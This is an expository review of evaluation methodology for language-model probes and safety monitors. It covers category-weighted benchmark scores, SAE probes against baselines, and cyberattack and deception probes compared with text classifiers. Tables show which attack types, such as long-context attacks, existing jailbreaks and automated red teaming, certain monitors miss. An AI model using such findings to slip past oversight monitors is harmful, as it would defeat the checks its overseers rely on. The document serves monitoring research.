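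A high ranking on a type of property also doesn't guarantee that a model behaves well on it. Holmes rankings correlated with those of OpenLLM, a leaderboard based on models' answers, at 77.5 for reasoning, 65.3 for morphology and between 54.7 and 58.0 for the other types. Some agreement is expected because larger models tend to do better on both. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 32 open-weight models and found that syntactic features extracted with probes failed to predict how well the models did on tests of specific English constructions.

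The mismatch between probing and behavioural results also appears when categories are compared. Of the 147 probing studies covered in *The Grammar of Transformers*, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial differences between phenomena. In behavioural tests, however, models did clearly better on agreement than on phenomena that also involve meaning. Publication bias may have raised the 85% figure, but it wouldn't obviously make the phenomena look alike.

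### Results on newer models

The most recent models in Holmes are from 2023, the generation of Llama 2 and Mixtral. Later studies cover newer models but far fewer properties, so it is unclear whether the Holmes rankings or the effects of tuning carry over.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* probes every layer of models including the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It compares inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, with lexical identity, the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes for inflection were about 90% to 100% accurate at every depth. Accuracy for lexical identity started at 80% to 100% and fell in later layers. The fall was steepest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

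Probes trained only on the last layer would identify a word's inflection easily but would often get its base form (its lexical identity) wrong. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there are many more base forms than inflections to choose from. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexical identity, so even the high scores for lexical identity in early layers may be due in large part to memorisation by the probe.

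*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tests six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers copied 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged the copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They fitted a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on pairs of sentences from BLiMP that differ in one point of grammar. The probe got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher score. They compared the probe with string probability, the average log-probability that the model gives to each sentence's tokens.

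The probe had higher overall accuracy than string probability in all six models. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, it chose correctly in 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for string probability. String probability did better on sentences that were all grammatical but differed in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award versus a battle. This contrast between categories, which BLiMP alone couldn't have shown, is the best evidence that the probe measures something closer to grammar than to general likelihood.

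### When the choice of average decides the winner

A researcher who wants one ranking has to combine the category scores, even if the scores in every category are good. Suppose a benchmark has eight syntax tasks and two discourse tasks. Model A scores 0.90 on each syntax task and 0.40 on each discourse task. Model B scores 0.82 on each syntax task and 0.60 on each discourse task.

| Way of combining the scores | Model A | Model B | Leader |
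|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the ten tasks | 0.80 | 0.776 | A |
| Mean over the two categories | 0.65 | 0.71 | B |
| Winning rate over the ten tasks | 80% | 20% | A |
| Winning rate, with equal weight for each category | 50% | 50% | neither |

Averaging over tasks gives syntax 80% of the weight only because there are more syntax datasets. If we average over categories instead, each discourse task gets four times the weight of a syntax task, and half of the result depends on two tasks.

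It is fair to object that any such weighting is arbitrary. One reply is to work out how much the conclusion depends on it. If syntax has weight $w$ and discourse has weight $1-w$, then A leads when

$$0.08\,w > 0.20\,(1-w), \qquad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

Someone choosing a model to check grammar might accept a weight that high, while someone choosing one to summarise long documents probably wouldn't. If one model led at every plausible weight, the choice of weight wouldn't matter. Often no single ranking is needed, and the two category scores are more useful than any average of them.

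The overall figures for instruction tuning in Holmes match an average that weights every dataset equally, so syntax and semantics together make up 68% of the result. Weighting the five types equally would raise the average effect of tuning from +2% to +3%. It would also change the sign for one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu-2 (a tuned version of Llama 2), from −2% to +0.4%. These changes are small, so the weighting matters less here than in the invented example.

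The grammaticality probe provides a real case in which the order changes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives results for 12 categories of BLiMP, and these are its accuracies on OLMo-3-7B:

| Category | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever" and similar words that need a negative context | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Quantifiers, such as "many" and "all" | 0.64 | 0.70 |
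| Subject–verb agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agreement of words such as "herself" | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Ellipsis, where a repeated word is left out | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| All pairs (95% confidence interval) | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Mean of the 12 categories | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The probe is slightly ahead over all pairs but slightly behind when scores are averaged over categories, because it loses in seven categories, ties in one and wins in four. Neither lead is large enough to matter. The results for individual categories are more useful. The probe leads by 16 points on words such as "ever" and trails by 16 on ellipsis. It was weak on ellipsis and on agreement of words such as "herself" in all six models, including those where it won easily overall.

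The results also depend on the metric. With AUROC instead of accuracy, each sentence is compared with every other sentence and not just with its partner, and the probe wins or ties in all 12 categories on OLMo-3-7B. Rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical. This effect mostly cancels out between partners, which share nearly all their words, but not between unrelated sentences.

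Researchers can do such checks only if they have the scores by category. *The Grammar of Transformers* found 25 papers that report BLiMP results for English, and 14 of them give only the average.

### Disputed borders

Another objection is that the categories are debatable. The tense of a main clause is a standard example. Conneau and colleagues classed it as semantic because it concerns when an event happened, but they called the boundary with syntax "somewhat arbitrary". Waldis and colleagues also put tense under semantics, though they noted that a test for wrongly formed tenses could count as syntax.

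Holmes says that it follows the original studies' classifications where possible, but it doesn't always do so. Conneau and colleagues classed subject number as semantic, but Holmes lists it under syntax. Holmes also has no surface type, so it puts sentence length under syntax and word content under semantics. The rule for words such as "ever" appears under syntax in the benchmark's description but under semantics in its table of datasets.

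Some of these disputes can't affect the conclusions. Holmes has two tense datasets among its 67 for semantics. Even if instruction tuning changed the winning rate on both by as much as 50% in either direction, removing them would leave an average change for semantics between −4.6% and −1.6%, which is still a loss.

A larger disagreement concerns argument structure, binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to), control and raising (which concern the unstated subjects of verbs), and island effects (limits on where a question word can move). Holmes counts these phenomena as syntax, but *The Grammar of Transformers* places them at the boundary between syntax and semantics. They account for 43 of the 75 syntax datasets in Holmes, so moving them to semantics could change the results for both types considerably.

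When researchers disagree about which category a dataset belongs in, they can recalculate the results with the dataset moved and trust only the conclusions that still hold. It also helps to choose the categories before seeing the scores, since otherwise a researcher could choose the ones that give the preferred result. Such disagreements don't justify returning to a single average, which also groups all these datasets together.

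### Spread within a category

A category average can hide differences between tasks, just as an overall average can. The encoder that Conneau and colleagues trained to reproduce its input averaged 58.3% on surface tasks, but it scored 99.1% on sentence length and 17.5% on word content.

Across more than 40 sentence encoders, higher scores on word content went with better results on every practical task tested, such as classifying reviews, while higher scores on sentence length went with worse results on most of them. An average over the surface group hides this difference.

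The semantic group has a similar problem. Averaging the word vectors in a sentence gave 89.1% on tense, but only 54.2% on detecting a replaced word and 54.8% on detecting swapped clauses, where guessing gives 50%. Most verbs in a sentence share a tense, so the average often reveals the main verb's tense without indicating which verb is the main one. The mean for the five semantic tasks, 72.0%, suggests that the averaged vectors capture some meaning, though they may capture very little.

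Reporting the lowest and highest scores next to each mean would reveal such cases, as would checking whether the tasks in a category rank models in a similar order. If they don't, the category is probably too broad and should be split. Holmes allows such a split because it groups datasets by phenomenon, then groups phenomena by type. For instance, 20 of its 67 semantics datasets concern semantic proto-roles, which are properties of the participants in an event, such as whether they physically exist. Averaging within each phenomenon first would keep proto-roles from having 20 times the influence of sentiment, which has one dataset.

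## Comparing probe families across training conditions

A single dataset is a poor basis for comparing probe families because it may suit one of them. A probe on SAE latents will do well if the label depends on a single word that one latent tracks, while a probe that averages over tokens may do better if the label depends on the tone of a whole paragraph. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that probes on SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested SAE probes on many datasets and found that they rarely performed best.

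### Picking the winner on test data

Even with many datasets, a comparison can mislead if the researcher tries several probes and reports the best test score. Suppose eleven probes all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and their measured scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Five of the probes belong to old families and six to a new one. The best of the five old probes will score 0.923 on average, and the best of all eleven 0.932. The new family seems to add almost 0.01, although it is no better than the others. If the researcher instead picks a probe using separate validation data, its expected test score is 0.90 with or without the new family.

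The ranking of probe designs can also change with how the random seed is chosen. Kramár and colleagues fitted each of their designs with 100 different seeds and report the weighted test error for the seed that did best on validation data and for the seed that did best on test data. One design had errors of 0.026 and 0.022, respectively, and another had errors of 0.035 and 0.018. The first design is better when the seed is chosen on validation data, but choosing it on test data makes the second look better.

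### The 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for probes. The tasks include detecting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long. Every test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

All the probes in the main comparison read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model. The five baseline methods were:

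- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most (PCA regression)
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an activation by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- an MLP

Each method had ten settings to choose from. The new family consisted of six SAE probes, each a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents from an autoencoder of one of three sizes.

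Some of the choices slightly favoured either the baselines or the SAE probes. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. They also used test scores, averaged over all the datasets, to choose the autoencoders and the number of latents, which should have helped the SAE probes. They acknowledge this as a slight leak of test data.

### Comparing toolboxes

To avoid picking winners on test data, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow. It asks whether someone who already has the baseline methods would gain from having the new family as well:

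1. For each task, fit every baseline method and pick the one with the highest validation AUROC.
2. Record that method's test AUROC.
3. Add the new family to the toolbox and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second, and average the differences over all tasks.

If $P$ is the set of baseline methods and $P'$ is the same set plus the new family, the difference on task $t$ is

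$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_t(m'_t) - \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_t(m_t),$$

where $m_t$ and $m'_t$ are the methods in $P$ and $P'$ with the highest validation AUROC.

The table works through three invented tasks with two baselines. Each cell gives the validation AUROC followed by the test AUROC.

| Task | Logistic regression | MLP | SAE probe | Old toolbox | New toolbox | Difference |
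|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Mean | | | | 0.877 | 0.867 | −0.01 |

The new toolbox uses the SAE probe on two of the three tasks, yet its average is lower. On task C the SAE probe did well on the validation data but not on the test data. Someone who picked the best test score for each task would get averages of 0.88 without the SAE probe and 0.89 with it, and would conclude that the probe helps. Picking on test data always favours a larger toolbox, because adding a method cannot lower the maximum.

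In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. With eleven equally good probes, it would by chance have picked an SAE probe on about 62 tasks if the six SAE probes varied independently, and still on about 19 if they behaved like a single probe.

One objection is that six extra probes give the selection more chances to pick one that does well only on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared the families directly and found that SAE probes did worse on average. The procedure also gives an SAE probe no credit for matching the best baseline, even if people could learn more by inspecting its latents.

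### Four harder conditions

The researchers expected SAE probes to have little advantage when data was plentiful and clean. If a few latents already correspond to the right concept, SAE probes should help most when there is too little good data to find a direction among thousands of activation dimensions. The researchers therefore tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | Settings | Comparison | Average result |
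|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 training examples | toolboxes | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples from 0.05 to 0.95, the same in training and test data | toolboxes | no meaningful gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels from 0 to 0.5, with clean test labels | logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |
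| Covariate shift | 8 test sets that differ from the training data, with 300 examples each | logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the toolbox procedure works only if the validation data resembles the test data. When many validation labels are wrong, the method that agrees with them most may not perform best on the test data.

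The most extreme settings are of little use for comparing the families. When half the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about the property, so no family can learn it. With very few training examples, many methods get a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke such ties in favour of SAE probes. The toolbox therefore often picked an SAE probe in this range, but the average still didn't improve.

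For covariate shift, two of the eight test sets were harder versions of grammar and entailment tasks, three changed the language of the text, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. The "living room" task shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant to the task helped a little on two of the three tasks examined, by 0.024 and 0.052. The drop from the original test data was much larger, so irrelevant latents don't explain most of it.

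Real label errors gave a more mixed result than artificial ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and took a majority vote. The vote differed from 25% of the original labels. Logistic regression, a probe on 128 latents and a single latent were about equally accurate overall against the vote. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. Since overall accuracy was similar, the order must have been roughly reversed on the other sentences. A probe with less freedom to fit the training labels seems to have reproduced fewer of their errors, but also to have learned less from the correct ones.

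The researchers repeated the comparison, leaving out covariate shift, on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no average benefit from SAE probes. They also used the smaller Gemma-2-2B to test eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better in standard conditions, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### How the baseline changes the result

Bricken and colleagues, who reported the original positive result, used every token instead of the last one. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and built their baseline by doing the same for each number in the activation. Taking the maximum is reasonable for latents, since a high value should mean that a concept appears somewhere, but it makes less sense for raw activations, because a single number usually has no meaning of its own.

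Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters on a random sample of their datasets:

| SAE probes | Baseline probes | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| highest value over all tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| better of the two on validation data | last token or attention probe, whichever is better on validation data | 8.7% |

The SAE probes won on 1 dataset at first, on 9 when only they had access to every token, and on 4 when the baseline also had access, through an attention probe. These counts are inferred from the paper's percentages, which correspond to wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. The change of baseline therefore altered the outcome on only a handful of datasets.

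A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues also favoured SAE probes. Its SAE probes used all the latents, combined over tokens and reduced to "on" or "off", but its baselines read a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced latents to "on" or "off", their SAE probes got worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the two studies need not contradict each other, and that the discrepancy shouldn't be attributed only to how they combined tokens, because their classifiers, chosen latents and baselines also differ.

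### Two linear probes with very different scores

Probes from the same family can also differ more than probes from different families. Kramár and colleagues reran their designs on 12 of the 113 datasets, using the same Gemma model and 100 seeds per design. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the logistic regression from the earlier study, also a linear probe, had 0.944. Their best designs reached 0.975, so the two linear probes differed by about four times as much as logistic regression and the best designs did.

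They attribute the low score to training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. Their results for different seeds support this. Choosing the best seed on test data helped the linear probe more than any other design, raising its AUROC by 0.014. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so if training had converged, the starting values should have made almost no difference.

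The settings may not fully explain the gap. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averages over all tokens, whereas the earlier logistic regression used only the last one. They list median scores for nine of the datasets, and grouping these by topic shows where the gap occurs.

| Topic | Their linear probe | Earlier logistic regression | Their attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| News categories (3 datasets) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
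| Ethics (4 datasets) | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Whether a description is short | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On news, where words throughout the text reveal the topic, their linear probe did at least as well as the earlier one. It did much worse than the earlier probe on ethics and TruthfulQA, where the answer depends on how the parts of a text fit together. A model may have combined those parts only by the last token, in which case averaging over all tokens would dilute the signal. But these tasks are also harder, so incomplete fitting might reduce accuracy more on them. Fitting the same linear probe to the last token with both sets of training settings would separate the two explanations.

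The weak linear probe also affects the paper's comparison of design choice with seed choice. Kramár and colleagues report that choosing the best design instead of the linear probe raised AUROC by 0.109, about ten times the average gain from choosing the best seed (0.011). Compared with the earlier logistic regression, which they use as the linear reference in their charts, the best design gains only about 0.03, or about three times the gain from the best seed.

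### Training with a handful of positive examples

A monitor for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few harmful ones, a more extreme imbalance than in the 113-task study, where positives made up at least 5% of the data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negatives help or whether training on equal numbers of each class works better.

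The comparison covered thirteen probes on two tasks. The first task, with 1,750 negative examples, was to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations. The second, with 340 negative examples, was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B when a prompt pressures it to contradict its earlier correct answer. Twelve of the probes combined one of three types (linear probes, SAE probes, and probes that compare an activation with the average of each class) with one of four ways of combining tokens. The thirteenth was an attention probe.

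The table gives the average change in AUROC from using all the negatives instead of a balanced set, for the five best probes.

| Test data | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.011 |

The extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce, probably because they gave the probes more examples of how ordinary activations vary. With 50 or more positives, there was little room for improvement. On text messages, using all the negatives lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate, by 0.031 with few positives and 0.059 with more, so the advantage may not hold on other data.

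Selection on test data is a risk here too. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept no validation set in their main experiment, because someone with three positive examples can't spare any for validation. They averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC, so they must have picked them by their test scores. They also fixed the probes' settings in advance, which may have suited some families better than others.

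The families responded differently when the researchers added spam examples written by a language model. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling them with real examples. With ten or twenty times as many, SAE probes continued to improve, while probes based on class averages got worse. A set of very similar synthetic emails can pull the class average away from real spam. The best family for scarce data may therefore depend on how much synthetic data the researcher adds.

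### Newer methods on the same tasks

Researchers have continued to use the 113 tasks, mostly to compare autoencoders. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduces an autoencoder that learns a linear transformation of the activation before it looks for matching latents. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on its latents were more accurate than probes on existing autoencoders' latents across the 36 tasks of another collection, SAEBench. The improvement was only marginal on the 113 tasks, so reporting SAEBench alone would have made the new method look stronger. In a comparison of larger autoencoders, the existing Matryoshka design did better at one of the two layers.

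The experiments by Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues don't establish their claim that improved autoencoders, including their own, have addressed the objections Kantamneni and colleagues raised. The experiments covered only the standard condition, without scarce data, noisy labels or shifted test sets. The baseline probe for raw activations could use only a few individual numbers from each activation, which makes it much weaker than a logistic regression on the whole activation.

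Small improvements on these tasks may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. From the standard deviation $s$ of the scores, he calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

On the 113 tasks, the threshold was 0.004 in accuracy for probes on one latent and 0.008 for probes on five. On SAEBench's original probing test, which uses fewer datasets, the thresholds were 0.035 and 0.012. The 113 tasks were the most reliable measure in the audit, but these thresholds account only for randomness in scoring. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. With probes on 16 latents, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

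The gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes seems to be real. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression detected those features with a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The test should suit autoencoders, because the activations are sums of a few features, which is the structure autoencoders are designed for. However, logistic regression had the advantage of training on labels for each feature.

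Even a reliable improvement in the average may come from one kind of task. Of the 113 tasks, 21 concern two-word phrases such as "living room" and "credit card". If a new family gained 0.05 on those and nothing on the other 92, its average would rise by 0.009, enough to pass Chanin's threshold for probes on five latents. That would support the claim that the new family is better at detecting phrases, but not that it is better in general. The broader claim would require gains on several kinds of task and in more than one training condition, against baselines that use the same tokens and are tuned as much.

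## Scoring by kind of input and kind of error

AUROC, the measure used to compare probes on the 113 tasks, treats positive and negative examples symmetrically. A monitor's false positives and false negatives rarely matter equally, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Researchers who build monitors therefore report the two separately, and often for several kinds of input.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

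Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose also that its monitor misses 8.6% of harmful requests and flags 0.7% of harmless ones, as one of the Gemini probes below does on short prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Harmless | 6,999 | 992,901 | 999,900 |

Only 91 of the 7,090 alarms are real, so precision is 1.3%. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful requests, $m$ the false negative rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

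$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Catching the other nine harmful requests would raise precision only to 1.4%. The false positive rate would have to fall from 0.7% to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a monitor that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

Whether 7,000 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the request, thousands of harmless requests are refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that text classifiers guarding Claude, Anthropic's assistant, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, which would mean about 3,800 extra refusals per million. If an alarm only triggers a second check, a false alarm mostly uses extra computing time.

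A very low false positive rate is also hard to verify. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ independent harmless examples. Gao uses a standard result to calculate how many examples are needed to be confident, at level $1-\delta$, that the true false positive rate is at most $\alpha$:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 examples, a 0.1% limit almost 3,000, and a 0.01% limit about 30,000. The examples must also resemble the traffic the monitor will see. In one of Gao's tests, a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases produced them in 14 of 75 (19%).

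### Nine kinds of prompt

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on nine categories of prompt. Two contain ordinary requests, which are short in one category and very long in the other (over 900,000 tokens on average). Two more contain "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened. Some of these are single prompts and others are conversations with several turns. The five harmful categories are short attacks, multi-turn attacks, long-context attacks, existing jailbreaks (known ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and automated red teaming, in which a language model rewrites attacks.

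The training data covered five of the nine categories, though only 41 of its 3,175 listed examples were multi-turn attacks. Even in those five, the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

The researchers chose the threshold for each probe that gave the lowest weighted error on validation data. Their overview of the data lists only short ordinary prompts and short attacks in the validation set, but an appendix also lists validation examples for other categories. The prompted Gemini classifiers output yes or no directly, so they have no threshold.

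The table gives false positive rates for the harmless categories and false negative rates for the attacks. The "EMA" column is the linear probe with an exponential moving average, and "rolling attention" is the rolling-mean probe with attention added.

| Category | In training | Linear, mean | Linear, EMA | Attention | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | yes | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
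| Ordinary, long | no | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | yes | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | yes | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | yes | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long-context attacks | no | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
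| Existing jailbreaks | no | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | no | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted total | | 6.18% | 8.63% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled linear probe misses 99.1% of long-context attacks but only 13.7% of short ones, which is not much worse than the other probes, so it looks usable when tested only on short prompts. Mean pooling dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, as in the earlier example with 1,000 tokens. A separate threshold for long prompts might catch some of the missed attacks. An AUROC for long prompts alone could show whether it would, which error rates at a single threshold can't.

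By contrast, the moving average misses only 1.7% of long-context attacks, but it flags 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

None of the 16 classifiers in the full comparison was best in every category. One attention probe, switched to MultiMax aggregation after training, had the lowest or joint lowest miss rate in four of the five attack categories, at most 4% in each. It also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, which makes it unusable in practice, but someone comparing the classifiers only on attacks would have chosen it.

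Whether a kind of input was in the training data does not explain the differences well. The rolling attention probe missed fewer of the existing jailbreaks, which were absent from training, than of the short attacks, which were present. It missed 42.5% of the automated red-teaming prompts, which were also absent, so inputs absent from training varied widely in difficulty.

Some categories are too small to support fine comparisons. Every rate for multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, so this category probably had only 61 test prompts, and one prompt changes the rate by 1.6 points. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 test examples the paper lists for long ordinary prompts. If those examples are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence, or 3,700 false alarms per million harmless prompts of this kind.

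### Combining the categories into one total

Kramár and colleagues give false negatives a weight of 5, false positives on hard negatives a weight of 2, and false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. Their published totals match a calculation that first averages the rates within each of these groups:

$$E = \frac{5A + 2H + 50O}{57},$$

where $A$ is the average over the five attack categories, $H$ the average over the two kinds of hard negative, and $O$ the average over the two kinds of ordinary traffic. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these averages are 11.5%, 16.9% and 0.5%, so

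$$E = \frac{57.5 + 33.8 + 25.0}{57} = 2.04\%.$$

The formula printed in the paper instead appears to apply the weights to each category separately. That would give Flash a total of about 3.1% and change the order of other classifiers. The rolling attention probe with MultiMax aggregation would score about 3.6% and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 4.1%. In the published totals, Pro is ahead, with 2.21% to the probe's 2.50%. According to the paper's text, this probe outperforms all the language models, but in the published totals it beats only the smallest, Flash Lite.

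What the weights mean depends on how common attacks are. The average cost per request is

$$\pi\, c_{\text{miss}}\, m + (1-\pi)\, c_{\text{alarm}}\, f,$$

where $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of missing an attack and $c_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of flagging an ordinary request. Weights of 5 and 50 fit this formula if $(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$ is ten times $\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}$. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a missed attack must then be about 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 is an attack, the ratio is only about 100. So the same weights can express quite different judgements about harm.

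Kramár and colleagues originally gave false negatives a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. They publish results for both weightings and chose the probes' thresholds again for each.

| Classifier | Total, false negatives weighted 1 | Total, false negatives weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94% | 2.21% |
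| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

With the lower weight, the order reverses completely. The probe's threshold rises, so it flags only 0.2% of short ordinary prompts but misses 16.7% of short attacks, about twice as many as before. The Gemini classifiers have the same error rates under both weightings, so we can calculate where their ranking switches. With the other two weights held at 2 and 50, Flash beats Pro when the weight on false negatives is above about 3.7.

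The totals are also sensitive to a few prompts. Wrongly flagging one long ordinary prompt adds about 0.05 points to a classifier's total, because there are only 812 long ordinary prompts and ordinary traffic has a high weight. Three more of these false alarms would nearly close the gap between Flash and Pro. Choosing between classifiers with similar totals is therefore unwise without looking at the categories that matter most for the service.

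### Comparison with monitors that read the text

A probe's main advantage over a text monitor is that it needs less compute. The text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probes use about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors with similar performance.

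McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B that detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. By AUROC, the probes were about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone where false positives directly affect users.

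Other comparisons are more favourable to probes. In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes had higher F1 scores than three commercial language models on WildGuard, a safety dataset. F1 depends on the share of harmful examples in the test set, so this result may not hold for traffic in which such examples are rare.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares monitors at the same refusal rate, 0.1% on the WildChat collection of user chats. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped almost as many attacks as a separate text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Matching refusal rates on general chat made the comparison fair overall but didn't equalise errors on scientific requests, which matters to anyone whose users are mostly scientists.

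Researchers can measure what activations add by comparing a text-only monitor with one that has both text and activations. Parrack and colleagues call the difference a "black-to-white performance boost" in a 2025 paper on deception probes. Gao made this comparison in four settings, with thresholds chosen in advance to keep the false alarm rate below 5%.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text only | AUROC, text and activations | Caught, text only | Caught, text and activations |
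|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| Refusal by the model | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| Agent obeys an injected instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| Agent fails a web task | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The gains in AUROC are small, from 0.013 to 0.036, but they can correspond to much larger gains at a strict threshold. On high-stakes requests, AUROC rose by 0.018 and the share caught rose by 26 percentage points. Part of that second rise may be due to the thresholds, which allowed false alarms in 0.3% of test cases for text alone and 0.7% for the combination. The text-only monitor was also weak because it used only features of the wording. McKenzie and colleagues, who created this dataset, found that a good language model reading the text could beat a probe.

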